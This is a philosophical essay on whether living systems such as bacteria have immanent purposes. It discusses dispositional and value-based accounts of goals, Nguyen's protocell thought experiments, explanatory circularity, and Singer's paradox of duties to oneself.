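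It is hard to say how high a bacterium's swimming ranks. Its receptors respond to the shape of sugar molecules and would respond just as strongly to a molecule of the same shape that did the cell no good, so the goodness of the sugar seems to make no difference to the swimming on any one occasion. It may have made a difference over many generations, since bacteria that swam towards sugar fed and divided more often than those that did not. But a biologist can explain this by the feeding and dividing, without calling either good. The swimming clearly has effects that help explain it and that are good for the cell. Whether it also occurs because those effects are good depends on whether their goodness is anything more than the feeding and dividing.

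### Eve and Steve

The crystals undergo selection but have no functions, and Nguyen argues that the reverse is also possible. His example comes from attempts to build living cells out of non-living chemicals. The biologist Steen Rasmussen counts a chemical system as alive if it combines a program (information that controls growth and reproduction), a metabolism (which takes in resources from the surroundings) and a container (which holds the system together and lets out waste). By 2016 Rasmussen's team had built systems with the container, the metabolism and most of the program, but could not yet get the DNA to copy itself.

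Nguyen calls the first such protocell that does everything on the list "Eve". One part, the metaboliser, takes in the resources Eve needs for growth and repair, and Eve would die without it. Nguyen concludes that taking in resources is the metaboliser's function. But Eve has no parents, so nothing the metaboliser did for Eve's ancestors can explain why it is there.

The obvious objection is that Eve's metaboliser, like the gears of a watch, has its function because its makers intended it to do something. Nguyen answers with a second protocell, Steve. Alice, who has built hundreds of protocells, hits her head and comes to believe that the metaboliser and the program have swapped roles. She still remembers how to put the molecules together, and she builds Steve as an exact duplicate of Eve, intending the part that is in fact the metaboliser to store information. That part still takes in resources,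 and Steve would die without it. If its function is to take in resources, that function cannot come from Alice's intention. Since Eve and Steve are identical down to the last particle, Nguyen argues that Eve's metaboliser must have the same biological function as Steve's, in addition to the one its makers gave it.

The argument has two weak points. First, Nguyen assumes that having a part with a biological function is an intrinsic property, one that exact duplicates must share. People who explain functions by their history deny this. They think a function is like the value of a two-pound coin, which a perfect forgery lacks. Second, Alice's mistake may not remove selection from the explanation. She puts the metaboliser where she does because that arrangement worked in her earlier protocells, and it worked because the part took in resources. Steve's metaboliser is therefore there because of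 what parts like it did before, even though Alice has forgotten what that was. Nguyen could rule this out by letting Steve form by chance, but he chose protocells to avoid such fantastic cases.

Even if we accept both cases, they do not show that functions involve value. Someone who thinks a part has a function because it helps keep the whole going can say the same about Eve and Steve without mentioning their good. Nguyen brings in value with a separate claim, the Teleological Conditional: a part of a living system has the function of doing something only if doing it is, in and of itself, good for that system. This explains why pumping blood is a function of the heart but making a thumping noise is not, since an animal would be no worse off with a silent heart. It also explains why letting infections through is not a function of a weakened immune system, however regularly it does so.

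Nguyen considers a man being tortured so terribly that he would be better off dead. His heart keeps him alive, which is bad for him overall, but pumping blood is surely still its function. Nguyen replies that the good need only be *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts for something even if other things outweigh it. This reply saves the claim but makes it easier to satisfy, because almost anything an organ does will be good in some respect.

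### Good simply, good for a thing, and good of its kind

An axiological account can mean different things depending on which use of "good" it adopts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* separates calling a state of affairs good simply ("It is good that you came") from saying that something is good for someone's welfare ("She is good for him") and from judging a knife as a knife ("That is a good knife"). The philosopher Peter Geach called this last use attributive.

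A system's goal need not make the world better. A malaria parasite multiplies inside a child's blood cells, and the world would be better if it did not. But if any simple organism has goals, multiplying is one of the parasite's. We also say the world is better when a storm sinks an invading fleet, but sinking the fleet was not the storm's goal. Whether a parasite's success makes the world better depends mostly on things outside the parasite, so this kind of goodness could hardly give the parasite a standard of its own.

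It seems more promising to identify a system's goals with what is *good for* it. In Bedau's account, saying that water is good for a plant means that water promotes the plant's own interests, which do not depend on the value anyone else places on the plant. The plant can have these interests without taking an interest in anything. On this reading, multiplying can be a parasite's goal because it is good for the parasite, even if it harms the child it infects. We can also say that a bacterium makes a mistake when it swims towards a poisonous chemical that resembles sugar, because its goal is food.

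A person can also pursue something she knows is bad for her. A smoker may want a cigarette while thinking it will do her no good, not even by giving her pleasure. Bedau's allowance for what people believe to be good does not cover her. Perhaps wanting something is a different way of having a goal, and only the goals of organisms without minds depend on their welfare. This position is defensible, but it gives up on a single account of goals.

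Ends that benefit only others, like the honeybee's when it stings, are harder for this account to explain. A nursing mammal uses up its own reserves, yet feeding the young is surely what milk glands are for. Nguyen discusses a more extreme case, in which animals that breed only once produce hormones that break down their own protein, probably to sustain them through mating, and die as a result. He says that this is still good for the animal, though not good overall, because being better able to reproduce is itself a pro tanto good. He could say the same about milk. But it isn't obvious why reproducing should be good *for the parent*, especially one that it kills. If the reason is that organisms have the goal of reproducing, then the goal explains the good, and this account needs the good to explain the goal.

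Things with no welfare, such as thermostats and marbles, have no goals of their own on this reading. That seems right, and it explains why the miscalibrated thermostat is faulty only by someone else's standard, since the householder may be worse off at 23 degrees but the thermostat never is. It is harder to say which things have a welfare. Bedau contrasts a plant with the whirlpool in a draining bath. More water keeps the whirlpool going but does it no good. Bedau admits that explaining the difference would require a theory of value, which he does not offer.

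Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson developed the idea that a living thing can be *good of its kind*. Thompson drew attention to sentences such as "Cats have four legs", which describe how a kind of animal lives. A three-legged cat does not make this sentence false, because the sentence is not about every cat, but it is a standard by which that cat is missing something. Foot used such standards to explain natural goodness and defect. A deer that cannot run is defective because deer escape predators by running.

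This account deals very well with ends that benefit others. Foot considered a wolf defective if it eats with the pack but does not join the hunt, even if it lives longer as a result. By the same reasoning, a bee that never stings can be a poor specimen, and a parasite that makes its host very ill can be a good one. Things with no welfare, such as knives and bombs, can also be good of their kind. But people decide what those kinds are for, so a standard that comes from a kind does not always belong to the thing itself. Foot and Thompson need living kinds to be different in this respect.

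Their view also has trouble with unusual individuals. Reid Blackman imagined a deer that avoids predators by camouflage instead of speed. Its colouring is good for it, but deer don't typically live by camouflage, so by the standard of its kind the colouring is at best a lucky accident. Eve, as the first protocell, belongs to no established kind. If we say that Eve is the only member of a new kind, we have to work out how that kind lives by looking at what Eve's parts do and what keeps Eve alive. The standard then seems to come from Eve's organisation or welfare, and calling it the standard of a kind adds very little.

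### Values in nature

Many philosophers would rather not use any of these senses in an account of biology, because they think science describes the world without evaluating it. Nguyen calls this position value-free naturalism and divides it into two claims, that everything real falls in principle within the scope of science and that no scientific fact is evaluative. He accepts the first claim but rejects the second. He argues that biologists state facts about functions and that functions involve what is good for organisms, so some scientific facts are evaluative.

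The value-free naturalist can reply that value comes from us. Bedau quotes the environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott, who holds that we project value onto nature through our feelings, and that nothing would be good or bad if all consciousness disappeared. Bedau answers that his account only ties purposes to values, so someone who thinks we project values can accept it and conclude that we project purposes too. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't help show that a bacterium has a purpose of its own, because if we project its good, we also project its purpose. An immanent account of this kind needs some things to be good for a bacterium even if no conscious being exists to value them.

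Bedau's better reply is that people worry about facts and values mainly because of ethics, and his account does not use ethical values. Water makes a plant healthier in a sense that has nothing to do with ethics, and a botanist can confirm this by experiment. Bedau adds that philosophers no longer agree on where to draw the line between facts and values. A naturalist can accept the experiment and still ask what the word "healthier" adds to the botanist's measurements of how fast the plant grows, how long it lives and how many seeds it sets. If being better off is just doing well on these measurements, the account contains no value that a naturalist need object to. But Bedau cannot say that lasting longer is always a benefit, because the whirlpool also lasts longer with more water. He needs to explain why lasting longer is good for the plant and not for the whirlpool, and so far we have only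 the intuition that there is a difference.

Another way to keep value out is to stop requiring an account to explain malfunction. The philosopher Robert Cummins analysed a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the whole. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a heart with a hole in it that cannot pump enough blood to sustain life lacks that function, rather than malfunctioning. The same method can assign functions to parts that contribute to disease or death. This is consistent, and it may be all a physiologist needs to explain how a body works, but it gives up one of our requirements for a purpose, that it set a standard the system can fail to meet.

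Nguyen objects that replacing the ordinary notion of function in this way makes many of our beliefs about functions false. He finds it obvious that the heart has the function of pumping blood partly because pumping blood is good for the animal, but he admits that he has no easy way to persuade someone who gives such intuitions less weight. The dispute seems to reach an impasse here, because even if intuition shows that we connect functions with benefit, a value-free naturalist can agree and say that biology no longer needs the connection.

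### Goods that depend on goals

The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler challenge Bedau's order of explanation more directly. They agree with him that plants and bacteria can be better or worse off, but they ask what makes acid rain bad for a maple. Maples have no feelings about losing their leaves, and if acid rain were bad only because people like to look at maples, the harm would be to those people. They think that without some explanation, any claim about what is good for a maple would be arbitrary.

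Basl and Sandler's own account explains what is good for a plant in terms of its goals. Flowers produce nectar because nectar attracted pollinators to ancestral plants. Basl and Sandler hold that this kind of history gives the parts of a plant ends, and that a plant made up of such parts is therefore a goal-directed system. Things are good for the plant if they help it achieve its goals and bad for it if they hinder it. On this view, sunlight is good for a maple because it helps the maple survive and reproduce, which are goals the maple already has.

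The same reasoning applies to artefacts. Engineers choose the parts of a thermostat because of what they do, so a thermostat has goals and a good of its own. Basl and Sandler accept this surprising result, and suggest that sitting in water would still be bad for our cast-iron pans even if human beings had died out. They do not conclude that we owe pans anything, since something can have a good without mattering morally. They also accept that a flower that came into being by pure chance would have no goals and no good, even if it were identical to one growing beside it. For Nguyen, who thinks that exact duplicates must have the same biological functions, this would be a reason to reject the theory.

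Basl and Sandler answer the suspicion that a thermostat's goals belong to its makers by comparing the thermostat to a child whose parents use genetics and upbringing to give her a strong desire to be a musician. She has the goal because of them, but it is still hers. They are right about the daughter, because her desire makes music her goal and would still do so if everyone forgot what her parents had wanted. But nothing in the miscalibrated thermostat makes 20 degrees its goal in this way, so its makers' intentions seem to ground that standard as well as cause it.

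Nguyen thinks Basl and Sandler's demand for an explanation is misplaced. He argues that people who explain functions by what is good for an organism need not deny that facts about its good have an explanation. They can disagree about what that explanation is, and their opponents have to show that none is possible. Nguyen can leave the question open if he only wants to defend the link between functions and value. But someone who wants to show that the bacterium has a purpose of its own has to answer it, because the bacterium's good is supposed to supply the standard. They can't use Basl and Sandler's explanation, because if staying alive is good for the bacterium only because it is already the bacterium's goal, then its being good cannot be what made it the goal.

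## The argument from explanatory dependence

The difficulty about what is good for a bacterium is one case of a more general problem. On an immanent account, having a purpose consists in something within the system. But a purpose is also supposed to explain things about the system, and it can hardly explain the facts that make it a purpose. One fact depends explanatorily on another when the second wholly or partly explains the first. The objection to immanent accounts is that they make this dependence circular.

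Nobody seems to have made this charge against both dispositional and axiological accounts in a single argument. The argument here is therefore a reconstruction, and the philosophers cited hold only the claims attributed to them.

### A goal and what it consists in

Against a dispositional account, the argument has three premises.

1. A system's own goal helps to explain why the system acts as it does.
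2. On a dispositional account, the system's having that goal consists in its being disposed to act that way.
3. Nothing helps to explain what it itself consists in.

If all three are true, a dispositional goal does not help explain why the system acts as it does, so it isn't a purpose of the system's own.

Premise 1 repeats one of the demands we made of the bacterium, but it doesn't specify what does the explaining. The future meal can't explain the bacterium's swimming, because the bacterium may never reach it. Kodaj considers whether the cause could instead be a merely possible event, such as the meal the bacterium eats in a nearby possible world where nothing goes wrong. He rejects this because merely possible things can't act on anything. (One of his reviewers pointed out that a child who learns that the bogeyman isn't in her room can stop worrying that it will hurt her.) Kodaj adds that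 the directedness of an interrupted process would then depend on events outside the actual world, when it was meant to be a feature of the thing itself. So the explanation has to be a fact that already holds, namely that the bacterium *has* sugar as its goal. Premise 2 is a natural next step because a dispositional account specifies what that fact is.

Premise 3 is easiest to see in a case without purposes. A drought consists in a long spell with little or no rain. A drought can explain why the crops died, but "It hasn't rained for months because there's a drought" doesn't explain why it hasn't rained.

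### One act and a standing disposition

The argument's force depends greatly on what "acts as it does" refers to. It can refer to a single act, such as a bacterium's run towards some sugar, or to the standing disposition to make such runs, which the bacterium has even when there is no sugar nearby.

The argument mostly fails for a single act, because a disposition can exist without the act. In an example from *Teleological Dispositions*, a vase is disposed to break when struck but melts instead. The disposition therefore does not consist in the act, so premise 3 does not prevent it from explaining the act. But the argument does apply to the early version of the dispositional account that Nissen called a "trial and success" theory. On that version, having a goal consists in an actual record of reaching an outcome by several routes, and the run at noon is part of that record.

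A disposition can be *free* to explain an act without explaining very much. In Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid*, a candidate for a medical degree says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. This is a poor explanation, but it does imply that the patient would not have dozed off anyway. The bacterium's disposition explains more. Suppose the bacteria in a dish start on all sides of a drop of sugar solution and gather round it. The path of each cell explains how that cell arrived, but their shared disposition explains why they all ended up in the same place, and why they would have done so from other starting points too.

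In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett sets a stricter test. When one physical account matches an account in terms of goals, he thinks that the physical account should prevail and that the other is false. For example, we can say that a thermostat does what it can to keep a room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit. We can also say that its switch closes at 66 and opens at 70, and explain this by a single mechanism without treating 68 as a goal.

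"False" seems too strong. A rough description can be true even when a more exact one is available, and a room at 68 degrees is still warm. But Bennett is right that the thermostat's goal explains nothing beyond what the rule about 66 and 70 already explains. Lewis's definition of a disposition, which Tugby quotes in full, also counts against treating the disposition as much of an explanation. On that definition, the blow and the underlying property that makes a glass fragile would together cause it to break, and the fragility itself would not be among the causes.

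However, Bennett's objection depends on there being a single mechanism. A rat that runs down a passage, swims across a flooded one and gnaws through a partition uses its body in different ways. If no one mechanism produces all of this behaviour, saying that the rat is after the food may tell us something that a description of any one mechanism would leave out. So a dispositional goal can help to explain particular acts, at least in a system with several ways of reaching the same goal.

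The standing disposition is harder to explain. Suppose someone asks why the bacterium is disposed to swim towards sugar, and we answer that sugar is its goal. On a dispositional account, this means that the bacterium is disposed to swim towards sugar because it is so disposed, which is circular.

By contrast, reductionists such as Nagel, as Tugby describes them, treat goal-directedness as a "here-and-now" property of a system's organisation and explain separately how the system came to have that organisation. This historical explanation appeals mainly to natural selection for organisms and mainly to the designers' intentions for machines. It is a good explanation, but it does not include the system's own goal.

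Someone who believes in irreducible powers can object that premise 2 gets things the wrong way round. Tugby's realist holds that the cat would chase a mouse because it has the goal of catching one, so the goal can explain what the cat would do. But if having that goal just *is* having a certain power, the goal cannot explain why the cat has that power. Tugby allows that lower-level powers may ground a whole system's power without the power reducing to them. In that case, the lower-level powers, not the goal, explain why the cat has its power.

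How much this matters depends on what we expect a purpose to explain. We often explain what a person does by her goals without expecting them to explain why she has them. For example, a woman's wish for a house explains why she saves, even though it does not explain why she wants a house. If purposes have to explain only behaviour, a dispositional theorist can accept the result without giving up the theory.

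On Kreines's reading, Kant wanted a purpose to explain why a system has the structure it has, and not only how its parts move once they are in place. Biologists often make claims of this kind, such as that a bacterium has receptors in order to find food. On a dispositional account, having those receptors is part of what makes the bacterium disposed to find food, and so part of what makes finding food its goal. The goal therefore can't explain why the receptors are there.

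### Laws and the events they summarise

A dispositional theorist might question premise 3 instead, by pointing to a similar puzzle about laws of nature. Many followers of Hume think that laws are summaries of events. On the version David Lewis made popular, a law is a generalisation that belongs to the simplest and most informative summary of everything that happens. The law that copper expands when heated is then true partly because individual copper rods expand when heated. But scientists also cite the law to explain why a particular rod expanded, so the rod's expansion seems to help explain itself.

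Barry Loewer, a philosopher who defends the Humean view, replied that two kinds of explanation are involved. The events ground the law, because they make it true. The law explains the events scientifically, by showing how each fits into a wider pattern. These are different relations, so they can run in opposite directions without forming a circle.

Marc Lange objected in 2013 that the two kinds of explanation are connected. If a balloon expands because the pressure is greater inside it than outside, and the impacts of countless molecules ground that difference, then the impacts also help to explain why the balloon expands. Lange argued that, in general, if one fact grounds a second, and the second scientifically explains a third, then the first helps to explain the third scientifically. The rod's expansion helps to ground the law, and the law explains the rod's expansion, so on Lange's principle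 the expansion helps to explain itself after all. Defenders of the Humean view have answered that the principle has exceptions.

A dispositional theorist could follow Loewer and say that the bacterium's disposition grounds its goal, while the goal scientifically explains the disposition. If Lange is right, this fails. Even if Loewer is right that such an explanation would not be circular, we would still need a reason to think that there is one. The law about copper can explain something about a rod because it covers much else, and it would still have been a law if nobody had ever heated that rod. But on a dispositional account, the bacterium's goal covers nothing beyond the disposition it is supposed to explain.

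Loewer's distinction is more useful when we want to explain one item in a larger pattern. A rat in a maze would go left if we blocked the passage on the right, go back if we blocked both, and set off in another direction if we started it from another entrance. We can make sense of any one of these facts by showing how it fits with the others. We can make sense of a single success in the same way on the "trial and success" theory, where the goal summarises a whole record of behaviour. But this does not explain why the rat has the whole set of responses.

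The rat's goal, the food, could make its many responses a single disposition without explaining why the rat has any of them. Similarly, the rivers that run into a lake form a single catchment because they all end at the lake, but the slope of the land, not the lake, makes the water run in each river. Saying that the goal unifies the responses looks circular if the rat's having the goal consists in its having that disposition. We can avoid the circle by distinguishing the food from the fact that the rat has food as its goal. The responses belong together because they all end at the food, and we can say this without mentioning anyone's goals.

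### Last month's drought

A better reply appeals to time. A drought in June cannot explain why it didn't rain in June, but it can help to explain why it didn't rain in July, because dry ground gives off less moisture, which in some regions reduces later rainfall. This explanation isn't circular, because the lack of rain in June and the lack of rain in July are different facts.

Similarly, a bacterium that is disposed at noon to swim towards sugar may find some and feed. It can then use the food to replace worn-out parts, including the receptors it uses to find sugar. At one o'clock it is still disposed to swim towards sugar, partly because it had that disposition at noon. If having the goal at noon consists in having the disposition at noon, then the goal at noon helps to explain the disposition at one. Premise 3 doesn't rule this out, since the earlier goal doesn't consist in the later disposition.

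Kant thought that this sort of explanation cannot account for the origin of the system. As Kreines sets out the reasoning, every complex system we know of came into being at some time, and before then the whole did not exist to bring about its own parts. Something else that contained an idea of the whole, such as a designer's mind, could bring about the parts, but then the system would be an artefact and its purpose would not be its own. This was one of Kant's main reasons for denying that we could know of any inner purposes in nature.

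Hegel's answer, according to Kreines, was that earlier members of the same kind can take the place of the designer's idea. A new leaf is on an elm because of what leaves of that type do for elms. Leaves like it kept earlier elms alive, so those elms could produce this one. Kreines considers the objection that the first members of the kind might have come about by chance. He replies on Hegel's behalf that if we have seen a watchmaker build a watch, we can say that the watch has a purpose without knowing what caused the watchmaker. That seems fair, since an explanation can be correct even if it leaves us with a further question.

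Avoiding the circle is not enough to give something a purpose, however. A granite boulder's past hardness helps explain why there is still a hard boulder in the river, since a softer rock would have worn away, but lasting is not the boulder's goal. Mossio and Bich (2017) similarly regard circular causation as necessary but not sufficient for intrinsic teleology. They think the parts of the system must also maintain one another by constraining the flow of matter and energy through it.

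The reply about the bacterium goes beyond the dispositional account, whatever else we may need. A thermostat has a plastic and persistent disposition to keep a room at a certain temperature, but doing so does nothing to keep its own switch working. If we accept the reply for the bacterium but not for the thermostat, we are relying on what the disposition does for the system that has it.

### A dilemma about value

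On an axiological account, a goal is more than a disposition, so the argument has to take another form. Suppose that sugar is the bacterium's goal at least partly because sugar is good for it. We can then ask what makes sugar good for it. If sugar is good for the bacterium because the bacterium already has certain ends, such as staying alive, then the account uses one purpose to explain another. If sugar is good independently of the bacterium, then the purpose has its source outside the bacterium, and the account is not immanent.

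Kant made a closely related point in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, in the same discussion as the Arctic sea animals. An advantage shows a purpose in nature only if the existence of whatever benefits is "in itself an end of nature", as Kreines quotes him, so the oil could be there for the hunters' sake only if the hunters' existence were already a purpose of nature. We could try to show this by finding something else that benefits from the hunters, but then we would have to show that its existence is a purpose of nature too. A series of benefits can extend a purpose from one thing to another only if there is already a purpose somewhere in the series.

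Kant was writing about how one thing benefits another, so to use his condition against an axiological account, we have to extend it to what is good for the thing itself. On the extended version, sugar's being good for the bacterium makes sugar a goal only if the bacterium's continued existence is already an end. This extension needs its own defence, but it fits the way we usually think about parts. A receptor can have the function of detecting sugar because this is good for a cell that has the end of staying alive. We could explain the functions of all the cell's parts in this way if we took for granted that the cell has an end, but we couldn't explain the end of the whole cell.

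The problem also arises for accounts that begin from organisation. *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, an article on the organisational approach to teleology, says this approach bases claims about purposes and functions on what benefits the organism. Anyone who does this must explain what makes something a benefit, and cannot simply say that it helps the organism reach its goals.

One way to escape the dilemma is to use two different ends. Sugar is a goal because it is good for the bacterium, and it is good for the bacterium because the bacterium has the end of staying alive. This is not yet circular, but it raises the question of whether staying alive is an end because it is good. If it is, we need to know what makes it good. If it is not, the axiological account does not explain the end on which all the others depend.

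We cannot extend the reply about time from causes to ends by saying that yesterday's ends make certain things good for the bacterium today. An explanation of the elm's leaf is no worse if the causes go back to something that was not an elm. But if the bacterium's having an end today consists in its having had one yesterday, it matters whether there was ever an end that did not come from an earlier one. Similarly, if Ann lends Ben ten pounds that she borrowed from Carl, Carl may have borrowed it too, but somebody must have had ten pounds that they did not borrow.

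Perhaps the bacterium's good and its goals depend on each other, with neither coming first. Some circles of this kind are harmless. If two playing cards lean against each other, each stays up because the other does. Both stay up because they have weight, the table is rough enough to stop them from slipping, and somebody placed them at the right angle. Something about the bacterium could similarly explain why it has both a good and goals, most obviously the way its parts keep the whole going. But then its organisation would ground its goals, and their goodness would only come along with them, whereas an axiological account was supposed to show that the goals hold partly *because* they are good.

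The dilemma's most serious weakness is that it overlooks that something could be good or bad for a system independently of the system's *ends* but not independently of the *system*. Pain is the best example. Plausibly, pain is bad for a dog because of how it feels, and the dog tries to avoid it for the same reason. On this view, what makes pain bad is a feeling in the dog, not an end the dog already has. Some philosophers would say instead that pain is bad only because the animal wants it to stop. If they are wrong, an axiological account can begin to explain the ends of any creature that can feel by appealing to feelings such as pain.

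This doesn't work for bacteria unless they can feel. What is good for a bacterium would have to depend on other facts about it, such as its chemistry. For example, certain poisons tear open a bacterium's membrane and its contents spill out, a fact that doesn't presuppose that the bacterium has any ends. But a whirlpool also comes apart when the bath runs dry. If coming apart is bad for the bacterium and not for the whirlpool, some difference between them must account for this, and it can't be that the bacterium is trying to stay alive. The dilemma doesn't rule out such a difference, but it does show that nobody can assume one without saying what it is.

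Someone could still object that the value comes from outside the bacterium. Even if the relevant facts are all about the bacterium, some principle must connect those facts with what is good for it, and that principle isn't in the bacterium, just as the law that makes a two-pound coin worth two pounds isn't in the coin. The comparison isn't very close, because Parliament could change the law on coinage and nobody could change a principle about what is good for bacteria. Still, a Platonist might regard such a principle as something real in its own right, on which the goodness of particular things depends. Someone who regards it as a general description of what is good for particular organisms won't think it adds an outside source of value.

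The dilemma works best against the view that a system's goals are whatever makes the world as a whole better, because that kind of goodness depends mostly on things outside the system.

### Purposes that explain nothing

The remaining option is to give up premise 1 and allow that a system can have a purpose of its own that doesn't explain anything. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* takes from Nahas and Sachs (2023) a distinction between two ways of finding a place for teleology in nature. One is to justify it as a way of explaining things in biology, and the other is to argue that organisms really are purposive. It seems possible to succeed at the second and fail at the first, just as a tree's shadow is real but doesn't explain the tree's shape.

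Hegel thought that accepting this would mean giving up our own purposes too. Kreines traces the worry to F. H. Jacobi, who feared that modern philosophy led to the view that mechanical causes produce everything that happens and thought has no effect. On that view, people who believe they acted out of love or anger, or because of a decision, are always wrong. Hegel agreed that an end that made no difference to what happens would only be a way of looking at it.

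This is right about people. If someone's wish for tea had nothing to do with the kettle's being on, then the kettle is not on because she wants tea. It is less clear that the same holds for a bacterium. We have no first-hand experience of what leads a bacterium to swim towards sugar, so we could discover that its purposes explain nothing without giving up beliefs about ourselves. But we would have to give up one of the demands we made at the beginning, which was meant to distinguish purposes from mere descriptions of what a thing tends to do.

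Giving up that demand would damage dispositional accounts the most. Such an account provides no standard by which a whole system could malfunction. If its goals also explained nothing, saying that a system had a goal would only describe one of its tendencies, and a marble in a bowl has tendencies too. But the argument does not require anyone to give up the demand. Dispositional goals can still explain particular acts, and sometimes why a system that maintains itself has the same disposition later on. The argument rules out only the claim that a system is organised as it is because of the goal that its present organisation gives it.

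An axiological account could give up the claim to explain behaviour and keep only a standard for judging it. Even if the chemistry of its receptors explained a bacterium's every movement, a poison could still be bad for it, and swimming towards the poison could still be a mistake. Some philosophers may be happy with that, but the account would still have to say where the standard comes from. It needs something to be good for the bacterium because of what the bacterium is like, not because of what it is already trying to do.

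## Whether a system can be answerable to itself

Suppose someone finds a fact about the bacterium that makes some things good for it and others bad, without presupposing that it is trying to do anything. The bacterium would then supply its own standard, as an immanent account requires. When a watch loses ten minutes a day, the people who rely on it can complain. But if the bacterium's standard comes from the bacterium itself, nobody else is in a position to complain, and it isn't obvious that the bacterium can fall short of anything.

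We can turn this worry into an argument by using the idea of being answerable.

1. A system's own purpose sets a standard that the system can fail to meet.
2. A standard binds a system only if the system has to answer to something for meeting it.
3. On an immanent account, the system could answer only to itself.
4. Nothing can owe a duty to itself.

If answering to something means owing it a duty, then no standard binds a system on an immanent account, and no system has a purpose of its own. A transcendent account seems to avoid this problem because the system answers to something else, though if that something is God, we can ask whether He answers to anyone.

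Like the argument about explanation, this one is a reconstruction. Philosophers have long defended its last premise, but they were writing about what people owe themselves, and they didn't make the rest of the argument.

### Singer's paradox

The modern case for the last premise comes from the philosopher Marcus Singer's article "On Duties to Oneself" (1959). Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, quotes its three premises: anyone who is owed a duty has a right against the person who owes it; anyone who has such a right can give it up, which frees the other person from the obligation; and nobody can release himself from an obligation.

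If Ann owes Ben five pounds, Ben can cancel the debt. If Ann owed herself five pounds, she could cancel the debt whenever she liked, so it is hard to see how she ever had to pay. Singer concluded that duties to oneself are impossible. He thought that when people say they owe it to themselves to do something, they only mean, emphatically, that they have every right to do it and would be foolish not to.

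Singer's argument concerns directed duties, which a person owes to someone. In Muñoz's example, a person who promises to water a neighbour's petunias but forgets has wronged the neighbour, not the petunias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* describes a man who promises a friend to stop wearing tacky hats. His duty is about what he himself wears, but he owes it to the friend. Jens Timmermann points out in *Kantian Duties to the Self Explained and Defended* that every duty concerns the person who has it, so a duty *to* oneself must be something more. Similarly, everyone can agree that a bacterium's purpose would concern the bacterium, but the argument needs the stronger claim that the bacterium would owe something to itself.

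Thomas Hobbes had already used similar reasoning about rulers. He thought that a sovereign who can repeal any law that troubles him is not subject to the law, because "he is free, that can be free when he will".

Most of Singer's critics reply that duties to oneself are not like debts. Muñoz traces this reply to Wick's *More About Duties to Oneself* (1960). It relies on Kant's distinction between juridical duties and others. Juridical duties concern what we do and not why we do it, other people can force us to comply, and the person we owe them to can release us. A duty to love one's neighbours because they matter is different, since the neighbours can't stop mattering at will and so can't release anyone from it. If duties to oneself are of this sort, we can have them without being able to waive them.

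Muñoz objects that duties no one can enforce are more like good advice. Whether or not he is right about people, the reply as it stands doesn't cover a bacterium, which has no motives. But the reply suggests that some standards depend on what a thing is like and not on anyone's say-so, in which case there may be nothing for anyone to waive.

### Dividing the system

In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant presented the problem as an antinomy, a pair of arguments that seem equally good but lead to opposite conclusions. The first argument is that whoever imposes an obligation can always release the person under it, so an obligation someone imposes on herself doesn't bind her at all. The second is that without duties to oneself there would be no duties of any kind. A duty to someone else binds a person only through a law that comes from her own reason, so in recognising the duty she also binds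 herself.

Kant thought that the contradiction disappears once we distinguish two senses of "human being". In the first sense, a human being is a part of nature whose reason can cause him to act, but the concept of obligation does not apply to him. In the second sense, he is a being with inner freedom, who can come under an obligation to the humanity in his own person.

It is not clear that Kant's solution works. If the two aspects of a person are two parties, then strictly speaking nobody owes *himself* anything. Muñoz regards views on which one part of a person owes something to another as a concession to Singer. If there is only one party, we still need to know why he can't release himself from the duty. A Kantian can answer that the humanity in a person is not his to dispose of. Whether or not the solution works for people, it doesn't extend to a bacterium, which has neither reason nor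 inner freedom.

But a bacterium does have parts, and perhaps these can answer to the whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*, Rousseau made a similar argument about citizens. Each citizen is only part of the sovereign people, so a citizen can owe duties to the sovereign, even though the sovereign can't owe duties to itself. If a heart is related to an animal as a citizen is to the sovereign, the heart can answer to the animal for pumping blood. This explains how a part can have a standard that comes from within the animal. It doesn't explain how the whole animal can have one, because the animal, like Rousseau's sovereign, would have to answer to itself.

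Paul Schofield divides a person's life by time instead. He agrees with Singer that we can't have duties from which we could release ourselves. But a man who smokes heavily at twenty may develop lung cancer at sixty, and from his perspective at sixty, he could legitimately demand that he smoke less at twenty. He can't waive this demand at twenty because he doesn't yet occupy that perspective. Schofield thinks the man is the same person at both ages, but with different wants, feelings and interests.

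Muñoz thinks this forbids too much. Someone who lets a dentist remove his wisdom teeth will be groggy and uncomfortable for a while, but will avoid worse trouble later. On Schofield's view, it seems, he can't agree to the discomfort on behalf of the perspective he will have during it, so he would wrong himself by having the operation, which can't be right.

What an organism does now can also leave it worse off later, but a bacterium has no later perspective from which to demand anything. If we appeal to its later condition instead, we face a version of Muñoz's objection. A maple that sheds its leaves in autumn can't make food for months, but it is more likely to survive the winter. If the maple in November had a claim against the maple in October, shedding the leaves would count as a failure. To avoid this, we need a standard for the maple's life as a whole, but then the thing that is answerable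 is again the same as the thing it answers to.

### Free to stop, but not free yet

Muñoz himself accepts that people can release themselves from some duties but denies that this makes the duties unreal. He borrows his main point from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who replied to Hobbes that being able to get free is different from being free already. Hobbes's sovereign can repeal the law, but until he does, it applies to him as it does to everyone else. Similarly, a student who could drop a course by signing a form still has to attend until she signs it.

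Muñoz also considers whether Hobbes's saying could be a truth of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If ◊p means that p is permissible, we can write the saying as

◊◊p → ◊p

which means that if it is permissible to make something permissible, it is permissible already. Muñoz's counterexample is a state that bans birthday cakes but lets people petition for an exception. Suppose that the state grants every petition. A man who hasn't petitioned is allowed to petition, and if he did, he would be allowed to bake a cake. But as things are, he isn't allowed to bake one. It is permissible for him to make baking permissible, but baking isn't permissible yet, so the formula is not a logical truth.

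Goals provide a simpler example. Kodaj imagines a man who sets out, for no particular reason, to count the blades of grass in his garden. Nobody else cares whether he succeeds, and he can give up whenever he likes. But if he counts one blade twice, he has miscounted. He could miscount without giving up, or the reverse. So someone can set a standard, be free to abandon it, and still fail to meet it.

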